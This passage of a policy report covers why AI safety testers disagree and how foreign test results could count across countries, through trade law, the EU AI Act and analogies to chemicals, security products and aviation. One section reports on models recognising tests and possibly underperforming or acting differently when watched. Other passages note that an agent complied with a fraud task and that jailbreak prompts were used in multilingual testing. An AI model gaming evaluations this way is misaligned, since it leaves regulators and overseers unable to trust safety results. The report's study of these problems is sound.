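According to ChinAI, most of CAICT's published results do not name the model. A foreign tester can learn that two of the 15 models were high risk, but not which two, and so cannot download them to check the result.

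## Why two testers can disagree about the same model

Two laboratories that know they have the same model and use the same questions can still report different results without either being careless or dishonest. They may have given the model different tools or numbers of attempts, graded its answers differently, or set different thresholds for passing.

The best record of disagreements between testers comes from the International Network, which links government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union, but not China. Its members ran three joint exercises between late 2024 and July 2025, more to learn why laboratories get different results than to score the models.

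### The first joint exercise

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks. One was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems probably already too easy to separate the best models. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it write out its reasoning. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

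The institutes exchanged code, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to two settings. They had set different limits on answer length and used different programs to extract the final answer from the model's text. A short limit can cut the model off before it answers, and a program written for one format can mark a correct answer in another format as wrong. Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2% after the correction, so about six in ten of the errors it first counted came from the set-up, not the model.

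On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to see whether a model invents answers, the laboratories chose different prompts on purpose.

| | United States | Singapore | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, after correction (%) | 96.4 | 96.2 | 94.8 |
| SQuAD2.0 (F1 score, %) | 82.7 | 77.5 | 73.3 |
| Prompt for SQuAD2.0 | detailed instructions, written reasoning | basic instructions, four examples | basic instructions, no examples |

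The F1 score rises when an answer contains more of the correct words and fewer others. The American score was more than nine points above the British one, although no one had made a mistake. The British figure shows how the model responds to a plain request, while the American figure shows what it can do for someone who has worked on the prompt. A buyer choosing a model for ordinary office staff may care more about the British figure. For a dangerous ability, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, because a serious attacker will also work on the prompt.

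### Effort, tools and hosting

That extra work is called elicitation, and it raises capability scores. A tester who does little of it can make a dangerous model look harmless. Elicitation also takes time, which outside testers often lack. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment as a result. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

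The third joint exercise, in 2025, measured the effects of several of these choices in tests of agents. The UK, Australian and EU testers gave two open-weight models, labelled E and F, hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, then changed one setting at a time (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

They first took away tools. Without direct access to either Python or the command line, the models solved somewhat fewer puzzles, though the testers' statistical analysis found no significant effect. The models often worked around the restriction, for instance by running command-line instructions from inside a Python script, but this could take many more tokens. When Model F lost its Python tool on one benchmark, its token use rose 120-fold. A laboratory that both withheld the tool and set a tight token limit could therefore record failures on tasks where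 another laboratory recorded successes.

Raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues warn that this may not hold for more capable models, and the later tests of Kimi K3 allowed 100 million tokens.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, from 0.55 to 1.15 cut Model E's average score on one benchmark by about 39% but changed Model F's score little. Identical settings therefore don't guarantee a fair comparison, since a temperature that suits one model may handicap another.

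The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. Model E solved about two-thirds of the puzzles in Intercode and about a tenth of those in Cybench, which is much harder. Two governments could therefore choose different respected public tests of hacking, run them correctly and publish scores for the same model that are more than 50 points apart.

Some attempts failed because of faults in the tests rather than a lack of ability. The instructions for one puzzle named a file to open as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. A keyword search found signs of missing files, timeouts or similar faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts on Intercode and 13% of Model E's. These faults probably made both models look weaker than they were, though a stronger model might have worked around many of them.

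Laboratories that name the same model may also be running different versions of it. A company that hosts an open-weight model can quantise the weights, storing them at lower precision to save memory, or accept only shorter inputs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that such choices can materially change a model's abilities. It recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2, and investigating any large gap. Even at a temperature of zero, answers can vary from run to run because of how the host groups users' requests.

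### Languages and graders

Most developers train and test their safeguards mainly in English. In the second exercise, which ended in mid-2025, nine members of the Network tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages. The United States does not appear among the participants in this exercise or the third. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human graders found on average 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and that results in other languages were generally slightly lower than in English.

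Some gaps between languages are larger than the averages show. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to jailbreak attempts only about half the time. The pattern reversed on privacy, where English scored 8 to 14 points below the best other language.

The third exercise had a second part, on fraud and leaks of private information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One model behaved safely in 57.1% of the English tasks and 47.4% of the Farsi ones. If the pass mark were 50%, a laboratory testing in English would have passed the model and one testing in Farsi would have failed it. Chance may explain part of that gap. If the tasks are a random sample, a model with a true score of 50% will usually score between about 42% and 58% on 156 of them.

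A good score in another language can also mislead. A smaller model leaked private information less often in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian reviewers suspected that it had failed to operate the tools it needed to do harm. They expected models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

Laboratories increasingly use another language model, known as a judge, to grade the answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. In the second exercise, the judge's verdicts differed from those of human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 10.6% of the Mandarin ones. If all these differences were in the same direction, the choice of grader alone would change the Japanese score by almost 19 points. Agents proved harder to grade than chatbots. In the third exercise, 15% to 41% of the verdicts differed from the human ones, depending on the judge and the language.

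Many of these errors occurred because a model opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful material anyway, and the judge gave it credit for the warning. One user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model mentioned legal concerns but explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer, but the human grader rejected it as encouragement. Judges were usually more lenient than people, though both judges in the third exercise were stricter than people in Mandarin. A laboratory that relied only on these judges would have rated the same agents safer than human graders did in most languages, but more dangerous in Mandarin.

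### Ten attempts and one pass line

Suppose two governments agree on the model, task, tools and grader. They also agree to fail any model that completes a simulated attack at least 50% of the time. The model succeeds in 10% of single attempts.

The first tester counts single attempts, gets 10% and passes the model. The second allows for an attacker who keeps trying, so it lets the model make ten attempts and counts the whole run as a success if any of them works. If *p* is the chance of success in one attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

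1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

The term (1 − *p*)^*k* is the chance that every attempt fails. With ten attempts at a 10% success rate, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%, the same as for Kimi K3 at that rate, so the second tester fails the model. The verdict changes at the seventh attempt, when this chance rises from 47% to 52%. A tester who counted a run as a success only if most of its ten attempts worked would report a score close to zero.

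All three figures describe the same model correctly. Counting any success in ten attempts makes sense for an attacker who writes an exploit at home and can check each version before using it. A company that wants to know whether an agent will do its job on a given try needs the single-attempt rate. The governments in the example had agreed on a 50% threshold but not on what it measured. A 50% threshold for at least one success in ten attempts is equivalent to a 6.7% threshold for single attempts.

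A benchmark's average success rate is not enough to calculate how many tasks a model will solve at least once in repeated attempts. If a model averages 10% on 100 tasks because it has a 10% chance on each, it will solve about 65 of them at least once in ten attempts. If it averages 10% because it always solves the same ten tasks and never the other 90, the total stays at ten. Real benchmarks fall in between. In the third exercise, Model F solved 45 of Intercode's 79 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39. Testers therefore need to publish results for each task, so that others can calculate the score under their own scoring rule.

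### What the Network asks of testers

The Network's July 2026 guidance addresses many of these problems. The Network's members wrote it for independent evaluators who run existing tests with automatic grading. They recommend that evaluators decide what ability they are measuring, and why, before they start. They also recommend choosing a benchmark that is neither too easy nor too hard for the model, and considering whether the developer could have trained on the questions.

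Testers comparing two models should always score them by the same rules. They may prompt the models differently if they want to find out the most each can do, because a model may do badly with a prompt that doesn't suit it even if it has the ability being tested.

The guidance recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts so that testers don't fit their prompts to the questions they report results on. The tester looks at two to five questions by hand, uses 70% to 80% of the total to refine prompts and settings, and keeps the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. These percentages are only a starting point. The split protects against overfitting but leaves a wide margin of error, because the published result for a 100-question benchmark might be based on only 25 questions.

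Testers should also run each question several times, compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with human ones, and report the margin of error. They should record the model version, host, settings and whether the safeguards were on, and keep complete logs, including the judge's. With these records, a second laboratory could find a fault like Singapore's without weeks of joint debugging.

The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives no thresholds for passing. It also excludes tests of safeguards, tests of how models tend to behave, and studies of how much a model helps a human user. Tests of agents, which made up most of the work on Kimi K3, are outside its scope too, although many of the practices apply to them. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will turn to agents next.

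Members have not settled how much less thorough a tester with little money may be, or how to test a finished product as opposed to the model inside it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use models through applications. A laboratory that tests the bare model and one that tests the application, with its filters and added tools, may reach opposite conclusions about what the public is exposed to.

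In a companion essay that UK AISI summarises, Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible but would withhold sensitive material, such as successful jailbreaks and questions about biological weapons. Publishing this material could help an attacker, but keeping it secret creates the same problem as CAISI's private benchmarks in the tests that governments care about most.

The guidance also builds mainly on a draft from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In February, CAISI (2026) noted that the Network's emerging consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work, and promised to keep advocating for US interests in the Network. But the practices in the guidance are ordinary good measurement, and a Chinese laboratory could adopt them without changing its position on which risks count.

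### Models that recognise a test

A safety certificate rests on the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did in the test. That assumption is weaker if the model can distinguish testing from use. A model that identifies a situation as a test might refuse a harmful request it would otherwise carry out, perform badly on purpose to seem less capable, or behave worse than usual because it treats the task as having no real consequences. In the third joint exercise, one agent complied with a request to invent a false identity and apply for a US social security number, but added that people should use such "simulations" responsibly.

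The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal activity during simulated conversations, and a judge scored each transcript for signs that the model took the situation to be a test. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge linked this belief to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5.

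The 43% does not mean Mythos 5.2 cheated in 43% of its tests. As Cheema objects, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the belief changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a regulator knows the score is less reliable but cannot correct it.

Other developers' models can also recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which was which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Models may recognise fewer tests when nobody asks them to. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to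 ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that within a few months Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to doing so nearly as well as American ones.

Researchers disagree about how much a model's recognition that it is being tested affects its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with conflicting results. In one, adding or removing a model's remarks about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, on open-weight reasoning models, the same kind of change had at most small effects on the answers. One explanation is that noticing a test and acting on it are different abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found the two vary independently.

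*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned because the model so often said it was being tested. The Network asks testers to report such remarks alongside their results, but it concedes that a model may recognise a test without saying so, and that there is no established way to measure this yet. Two laboratories could therefore follow the guidance exactly and still disagree because one laboratory's test looked more like real use.

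### Disagreements that shared methods cannot remove

Better methods would remove much of the disagreement that the joint exercises uncovered. Laboratories can agree on answer lengths, correct a file name, use the same host and report results for both one attempt and ten. They can translate a test into the same languages and check the judge against people who speak them. Chance will still cause some differences, especially when a model's true score is near the pass line, but larger samples reduce them.

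Testers would have other disagreements even if their measurements were perfect. The graders in the third exercise read the same transcripts but disagreed about what counted as harm. They argued over whether an agent that helps to unblock a website has done something unsafe, and whether it may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. A Chinese official and an American one could read the same log of an agent getting past a website block and disagree about whether it had committed a violation or provided a useful service.

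National law can make testers disagree in the same way. Canadian reviewers in the second exercise found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because copyright in his work had expired in Canada in 2016, 50 years after his death. Britain protects books for 70 years after the author's death, so a model that reproduced the poem would break the rules there but not in Canada, however carefully the two laboratories coordinated.

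How much risk to accept is also a political choice. A government whose hospitals run old, poorly defended networks has reason to set a stricter limit on a model's hacking ability than one whose hospitals are well protected. A government that strongly wants a model's economic benefits may accept more risk. Testers can tell both governments how often the model succeeds, in how many attempts and under what conditions, and each can apply its own limit to the same results.

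## How a test result comes to count in another country

A government that receives a foreign test report, with complete logs and a margin of error, can use it in three ways. It can weigh the report as evidence alongside whatever else it knows. It can accept the report in place of its own test. Or it can treat the report as proof that the model complies with an international standard. Each use needs more agreement between countries than the one before.

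### Evidence, equivalence and compliance

British and American testers found that Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts. Another country, such as India, could use that finding as evidence today without a treaty, if it had grounds for trusting the testers and enough detail to see what they had done. It could also give the finding little weight because the simulated network had no defenders.

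India would first need a requirement of its own that the test could check before it could accept the finding as equivalent. Its officials would then have to conclude that the foreign method gave as much assurance as an Indian test. If the Indian rule set a maximum success rate, they could reasonably refuse, because ten attempts are too few to estimate the actual rate well. India could make this decision alone and reverse it later.

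India alone could not establish compliance with an international standard. Several countries would have to adopt the same requirement and agree on how to check it and whose finding is final. UK AISI and CAISI did not say that Kimi K3 violated an international standard, and they had none to apply.

### What exists for frontier models

ISO and IEC, two organisations in Geneva whose members include the Chinese and American national standards bodies, are the obvious place to look for such a standard. Their joint AI committee has published more than 30 documents. The best known is ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, which sets out how an organisation should assign responsibility for AI, assess risks and keep records. Outside auditors can certify that a company does these things, and Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. An auditor can certify a company without checking whether its model can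 write a browser exploit, because the standard contains no such test and sets no passing score.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to what a frontier standard would need. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each developer still proposes its own risk levels and explains to the European Commission why it finds them acceptable.

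At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies voluntarily committed to define thresholds for intolerable risk and not to release a model that crossed them. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and China's Zhipu, now Z.ai. Since each company chooses its own thresholds, Z.ai and OpenAI could each keep the promise while releasing models that the other would have held back.

| Instrument | Legal force | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
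|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it | the organisation |
| Seoul commitments | none | the developer |
| EU Code of Practice | voluntary way to meet a binding EU duty | the developer, with review by the Commission |
| China's 2025 standard for generative AI services | formally voluntary, required in practice | the standard itself, but not for hacking or weapons |

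Of the four, only the Chinese standard has a common numerical pass mark, and it applies to what a chatbot writes. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States, Britain and the EU signed in September 2024, is a treaty, but its duties on human rights, democracy and the rule of law are general, and it contains no test for a dangerous model.

### What WTO members have agreed to accept

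The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* has set rules on foreign test results since 1995. It covers technical regulations, which are mandatory product requirements, and conformity assessment procedures, which check whether products meet them. Governments may protect safety at the level they consider appropriate, but they may not discriminate against foreign products or restrict trade more than they need to.

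Article 2.4 covers the requirements themselves. If a relevant international standard exists or is nearly complete, a government must base its regulation on that standard unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for the government's purpose. Peru won a case on this point in 2002. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for one species, while an international food standard let sellers use it for others with a qualifying word such as "Pacific". The WTO's Appellate Body ruled that the EU should have based its regulation on the standard.

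When a government regulates for a purpose such as safety or national security and follows an international standard, Article 2.5 requires other members to presume that the regulation is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. They can still try to prove otherwise.

An international AI standard would therefore have legal weight, but not every group of countries can write one. The agreement defines an international body as one open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ISO meets this definition. The International Network, which does not include China, probably does not meet it unless it opens its membership. Even if the United States and Britain both considered a test excellent, it would still be a national or allied test, and Article 2.4 would not oblige China to use it.

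Article 6.1 requires members to accept the results of each other's conformity assessments "whenever possible", even if the procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure offers equivalent assurance. The importing government makes that judgement. It may first want to discuss whether the foreign laboratory is competent and will remain so, and it must take accreditation into account. It may also limit acceptance to laboratories that the exporting government has designated.

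Suppose Brazil bans any model that completes a certain simulated attack in more than 20% of attempts. If a Japanese laboratory checks a model against Brazil's limit by an equivalent method, Article 6.1 requires Brazil to accept the result where possible. If the laboratory instead certifies that the model meets a Japanese limit of 40%, Brazil would have to recognize Japan's regulation as equivalent to its own for that certificate to count. Under Article 2.7, governments need only give "positive consideration" to recognizing another country's regulation in this way.

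Article 6.3 of the WTO agreement encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when other members ask, but does not require them to conclude one. Members that do conclude one must notify the others if it could significantly affect trade. The WTO agreement also encourages them to discuss similar agreements with other members that want them.

CAISI's published reports do not yet qualify for acceptance under Article 6.1. The agreement defines a conformity assessment procedure as one that determines whether a product fulfils a requirement in a regulation or standard. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 did not apply any such requirement, so it produced no finding of conformity for other countries to accept.

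### Whether the agreement reaches AI models

Governments already bring AI rules to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement. The EU notified its draft AI Act in 2021, and members increasingly notify measures on software, drones and autonomous vehicles, according to slides by Locks (2023). China complained to the committee in 2022 that the EU's definition of an AI system was too broad. But notifying a measure does not prove that the agreement covers it, and the agreement excludes services.

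A medical scanner sold with a model inside is a product, so the agreement applies. If a hospital sends its images to a closed model on a company's servers, the arrangement looks much more like buying a service. Downloaded weights are harder to classify because the customer receives a file and runs it on their own computers, as with other software. IISD's *International Trade and Artificial Intelligence* describes the boundary between digital goods and services as unsettled after 25 years of WTO talks. Benifei (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that AI affects goods, services and data flows at once.

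Services come under a separate WTO agreement, which allows but does not require governments to recognise foreign licences and certificates. The stronger recognition rules for goods would thus apply to a robot and perhaps to Kimi K3's weights, but probably not to the closed models that American companies sell through their servers. The article *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (2024) finds that the EU AI Act's bans on certain systems could conflict with both agreements. No WTO ruling has settled how either agreement applies to a frontier model.

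National security weakens these duties further. The agreement lists it as a legitimate reason for a technical regulation and for departing from international guides on conformity assessment. Governments may also withhold information if they think disclosing it would harm their essential security interests. An American official could therefore defend a separate US test of Chinese models even if ISO had published a good one, though the US would have to explain why the ISO test was unsuitable.

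The WTO's main agreement on goods has a broader security exception, but lawyers disagree about whether it also covers technical regulations. In 2022 a WTO panel rejected the American argument that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States, which holds that each country decides questions of national security for itself, appealed to the Appellate Body. That body has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019, so the ruling had no effect. If China won a case against an American testing rule, the United States could block the ruling in the same way.

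### Foreign tests under the EU AI Act

The EU has binding rules for frontier models, so a foreign evaluation could in principle help a company meet a legal duty there. Article 39 of the AI Act seems at first to allow this. It covers notified bodies, which are organisations officially authorised to check AI systems against EU requirements. A foreign organisation may do this work if its country has an agreement with the EU and the organisation meets the requirements for European bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. The article's wording is unchanged in the European Commission's *Article 39*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments.

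Recital 127 of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39 Conformity Assessment Bodies of Third Countries* reproduces, describes recognising competent foreign bodies' results as in line with the EU's WTO commitments. But the EU would first have to conclude an agreement covering AI, since its older agreements with the United States, Japan and others cover goods such as telecoms equipment. Even with an agreement, the foreign body would have to test against EU requirements, so a certificate that a model met an American or Chinese requirement would not count.

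Article 39 also does not cover general-purpose models such as Kimi K3 and GPT-6 Astra, which have separate rules. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Act requires conformity assessments only for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education or biometric identification. For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider does its own assessment without a notified body.

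Those rules make the developer of a model with "systemic risk" responsible for evaluating it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, the developer must use standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and must carry out and document test attacks on the model. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025.

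Under *Article 55*, a developer can show compliance by following the Code of Practice or, once one exists, a European harmonised standard. Otherwise it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. None of these options gives automatic effect to a foreign government's evaluation.

The developer can still submit such an evaluation as evidence. OpenAI could include UK AISI's work on GPT-6 Astra in its documents for the Commission, which might find it more convincing than OpenAI's own tests. Under the Code, developers should also generally bring in qualified independent evaluators, and a foreign government institute could plausibly be one. OpenAI would still be responsible for anything the institute had not tested.

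The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, through its AI Office. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it may do so if the developer provides insufficient information or if the Commission's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. A foreign report could prompt such an alert. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. If it appointed someone who had worked for UK AISI, the result would still be an EU evaluation, not EU recognition of a British verdict.

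European standards writers are studying how outside bodies might certify AI. A European technical report listed in iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* identifies gaps in existing schemes, including problems with measurement and data quality. Other industries took years to fill such gaps, and three of them show what governments needed before they would rely on foreign tests.

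### Chemicals

Before a company can sell a new pesticide or industrial chemical, most governments want to know whether it causes cancer, harms fish or builds up in the body. Repeating every study in every country would be expensive and kill more laboratory animals. In 1981 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, made a binding decision to accept each other's safety data under a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data.

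For its results to count in another country, a study has to meet two conditions. First, the laboratory must follow an OECD test guideline, which sets out the method. One guideline, for example, describes how to expose bacteria to a chemical and count the mutations. Second, the laboratory must follow the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. Under these principles, a named director takes responsibility for the study, the staff write a plan before they start, quality inspectors who do not work on the study check it, and the laboratory keeps the raw data.

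Government inspectors visit the laboratories and audit individual studies. Teams from other countries then evaluate the inspectors. A regulator in Canada can accept a study from a Korean laboratory that no Canadian has visited, because Korea inspects the laboratory and other members have checked how Korea does so.

The system grew partly out of a fraud that American regulators discovered in the 1970s. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, then one of the largest testing companies in the US, had falsified safety studies. The US government responded with rules on laboratory practice, which the OECD later drew on. Countries outside the OECD can join the system if they accept the same duties, and India, Brazil and South Africa are among those that have. China had still not joined in 2025. The OECD estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and industry more than €309 million a year.

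Members have to accept each other's data but not each other's conclusions. Atrazine, a weedkiller that seeps into groundwater, is an example. The EU allows at most 0.1 micrograms of any single pesticide in a litre of drinking water, while the US limit for atrazine is 3 micrograms. Chemists on both sides can agree that a litre of water contains 1 microgram of atrazine, but that amount is legal in the United States and ten times the EU limit. The EU withdrew atrazine's approval in 2004, and American farmers still use it.

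AI testing has some of what allows a test result to count in another country. The International Network's guidance, which covers planning, repeated runs and complete records, resembles an early test guideline. For open-weight models, laboratories can also confirm that they have the same model by comparing hashes, which are short codes calculated from the model file that change if anyone alters the weights. But no government inspects AI testing laboratories against common rules, and no team of foreign officials checks the inspectors.

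AI tests also go out of date much faster. Toxicologists have used the bacterial mutation test since the 1970s, whereas AI models can reach near-maximum scores on a hard benchmark in little more than a year. Countries in an AI version of the OECD system would therefore have to agree on how laboratories design and check new tests, rather than rely on a fixed list.

### Security products

The Common Criteria arrangement is closer to AI in subject. It covers firewalls, smart cards, operating systems and other IT products whose failure could help an attacker. Five Western countries signed the first version in 1998, and about 30 now take part, including India, Japan and Turkey.

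The developer first writes a security target, a document that names the product's exact version and configuration, the threats it should resist and the functions that protect it. A licensed laboratory examines the developer's evidence and tests the product against the security target. A national certification body supervises the laboratory and issues a certificate, which the other participants agree to recognise. Participants also periodically assess each other's certification bodies.

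The certificate therefore means the product meets the claims in its security target, under the stated conditions. Buyers who use another version or configuration cannot assume the same protection. An AI equivalent would have to specify the model, its tools and the safeguards around it. It would also need a way to handle updates, since a developer may change a hosted model without changing its name.

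Common Criteria has seven assurance levels, and laboratories examine a product more deeply at each higher level. The original participants recognised each other's certificates up to level 4, at which the laboratory looks at part of the source code. In 2014 they lowered the general ceiling to level 2. They can still recognise higher certificates for products that meet detailed requirements written by an international group of experts for that type of product. The reform was meant to make results more comparable and evaluations cheaper. The limit is also sensible, because governments accept foreign work more readily when everyone has agreed in detail on what to check.

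A participating government may also refuse to recognise a certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. Germany, for example, can accept a French certificate for an ordinary office firewall and still run its own tests before connecting it to a military network.

China does not participate, although it has adopted the underlying international standard as a national one. China and the United States can therefore use much the same vocabulary and methods for testing a firewall without recognising each other's certificates. A shared AI standard would not be enough for mutual recognition either. Each country would still need a reason to trust the other's laboratories, and probably an exception for sensitive uses.

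Governments could start by recognising each other's black-box results on a few agreed AI risks, while keeping their own tests for models in military or hospital networks. Allied countries could do this soon. It would be harder for the United States and China, because the tests they most want to keep secret concern the risks that both say they care about.

### Aircraft

Aviation regulators rely on each other's safety reviews, even though an aircraft failure can kill hundreds of people. The country where a manufacturer designs an aircraft certifies the design. Other regulators then validate that certificate, usually by focusing on new features and on differences between their rules. They can do this because American and European design requirements are very similar, and the regulators have worked together for decades and can ask for the underlying documents.

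The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and Europe's regulator, EASA, validated the certificate the same month. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

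Regulators that had relied on the American certificate for the 737 MAX for two years stopped relying on it within days of the second crash. China's regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the day after the crash, and EASA followed on 12 March. That day the FAA's acting head said that the agency's review had found no basis for grounding the aircraft, but the FAA grounded it the next day.

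Officials from nine foreign regulators, including China's, then joined a technical review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls. They reported in October 2019 that the FAA had too little information about MCAS to assess it properly. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. In a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

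After the FAA cleared a modified Boeing 737 MAX to fly in November 2020, foreign regulators still made their own decisions. EASA, the European regulator, carried out its own review and flight tests and cleared the plane in January 2021. Some of its conditions differed from the FAA's, such as letting pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

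The grounding supports the Chinese view that one country's verdict should not be final. China acted first, and the American regulator turned out to be wrong. But the case also shows that a government needs what the aviation authorities had to withdraw its trust responsibly: their own engineers, crash data and an established procedure for grounding aircraft. Investigators from several countries could also examine the evidence under international rules on accidents.

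AI has little of this. UK AISI and CAISI could repeat much of each other's work, but most governments have no comparable laboratory. The new US-Chinese channel for AI incidents has no public definition of an incident. If a regulator finds a fault in an open-weight model, it cannot stop people from using copies they have already downloaded.

### Measurements and pass lines

The best argument for accepting foreign tests is that a competent laboratory's measurement is valid whichever country it comes from. If British and Chinese testers run the same weights in the same simulated network, their nationality does not affect the number of completed attacks. Beijing does not have to trust CAISI's findings on Kimi K3, because a Chinese laboratory can repeat the public part of the work.

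The same argument applies to Chinese tests of American models. If Chinese researchers measured a serious weakness in an American model and published their method, the United States could not dismiss the result simply because it came from China. Few American proposals for testing Chinese models discuss this possibility.

The argument requires more than competence. The FAA had excellent engineers but still reached the wrong conclusion because it lacked essential information. Selective publication can also mislead, even if every published number is correct. The reports about CAISI suggest that officials could release findings on a rival's weak models and hold back others. The chemical system partly addresses these problems by requiring laboratories to plan their studies in advance and keep all the data for inspectors.

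The best argument against one country's tests counting internationally is that choosing which risks to test for and what counts as a pass is a policy decision, which one state cannot make for others. The EU and the United States have had different limits for atrazine for over 20 years, and neither treats the other's limit as a scientific error. Yuyuantantian has good reason to object to an American company's standard becoming everyone's.

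Despite that objection, a country can still set limits for its own market. WTO rules expressly leave room for this, and China does it for every public chatbot service. The United States can therefore say that a model which failed an American test may not be sold there, but not that the model has violated an international rule.

Open weights pose another problem for the Chinese argument. Once Moonshot publishes a model, hackers anywhere can use it against a hospital in Kenya, whatever limit Kenya would have set. A government that lets its companies publish powerful weights is also choosing for other countries, as Washington does when it exempts American open-weight models from review. Neither Beijing nor Washington can consistently call pass lines a domestic matter while its own choices have such effects abroad.

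### American tests as a condition of market access

Two proposals from 2026 would use American test results to decide who may sell in the United States. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, American and Chinese, for risks from hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control. Only models that passed could enter the US market, and they could lose access if later tests revealed a flaw. The essay doesn't specify who would do the testing, though it favors a neutral international agency eventually.

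The essay presents this as an alternative to a ban. American officials had discussed using emergency powers against Chinese models, and 179 AI companies had signed a letter against restricting open-weight ones. The essay also notes that China already requires foreign and domestic developers to pass its own review before offering a model to the public. Beijing would therefore find it hard to object in principle to testing as a condition of market access, though it could fairly object to particular tests.

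Equal treatment is the proposal's main strength. The proposal would require more of American developers than the 2026 voluntary programme does, and it would be far easier to defend under trade law than a test for Chinese models alone. If WTO rules on products applied, the United States would also have to consider results from Chinese laboratories. For now, it could reasonably reject CAICT's published results because most do not name the model tested.

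The hard part is setting the pass mark. Suppose the United States refused any model that completed the simulated network attack even once in ten attempts with its outer safeguards off. Kimi K3 would fail, but so would the best American models, which completed it six and seven times. If the testers left the safeguards on, closed models might pass by refusing the task. Open-weight models would have trouble passing a realistic version of that test, because users can remove their safeguards. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a rule that never mentioned China could favour American companies, even if the United States adopted it only because of a reasonable concern about removable safeguards.

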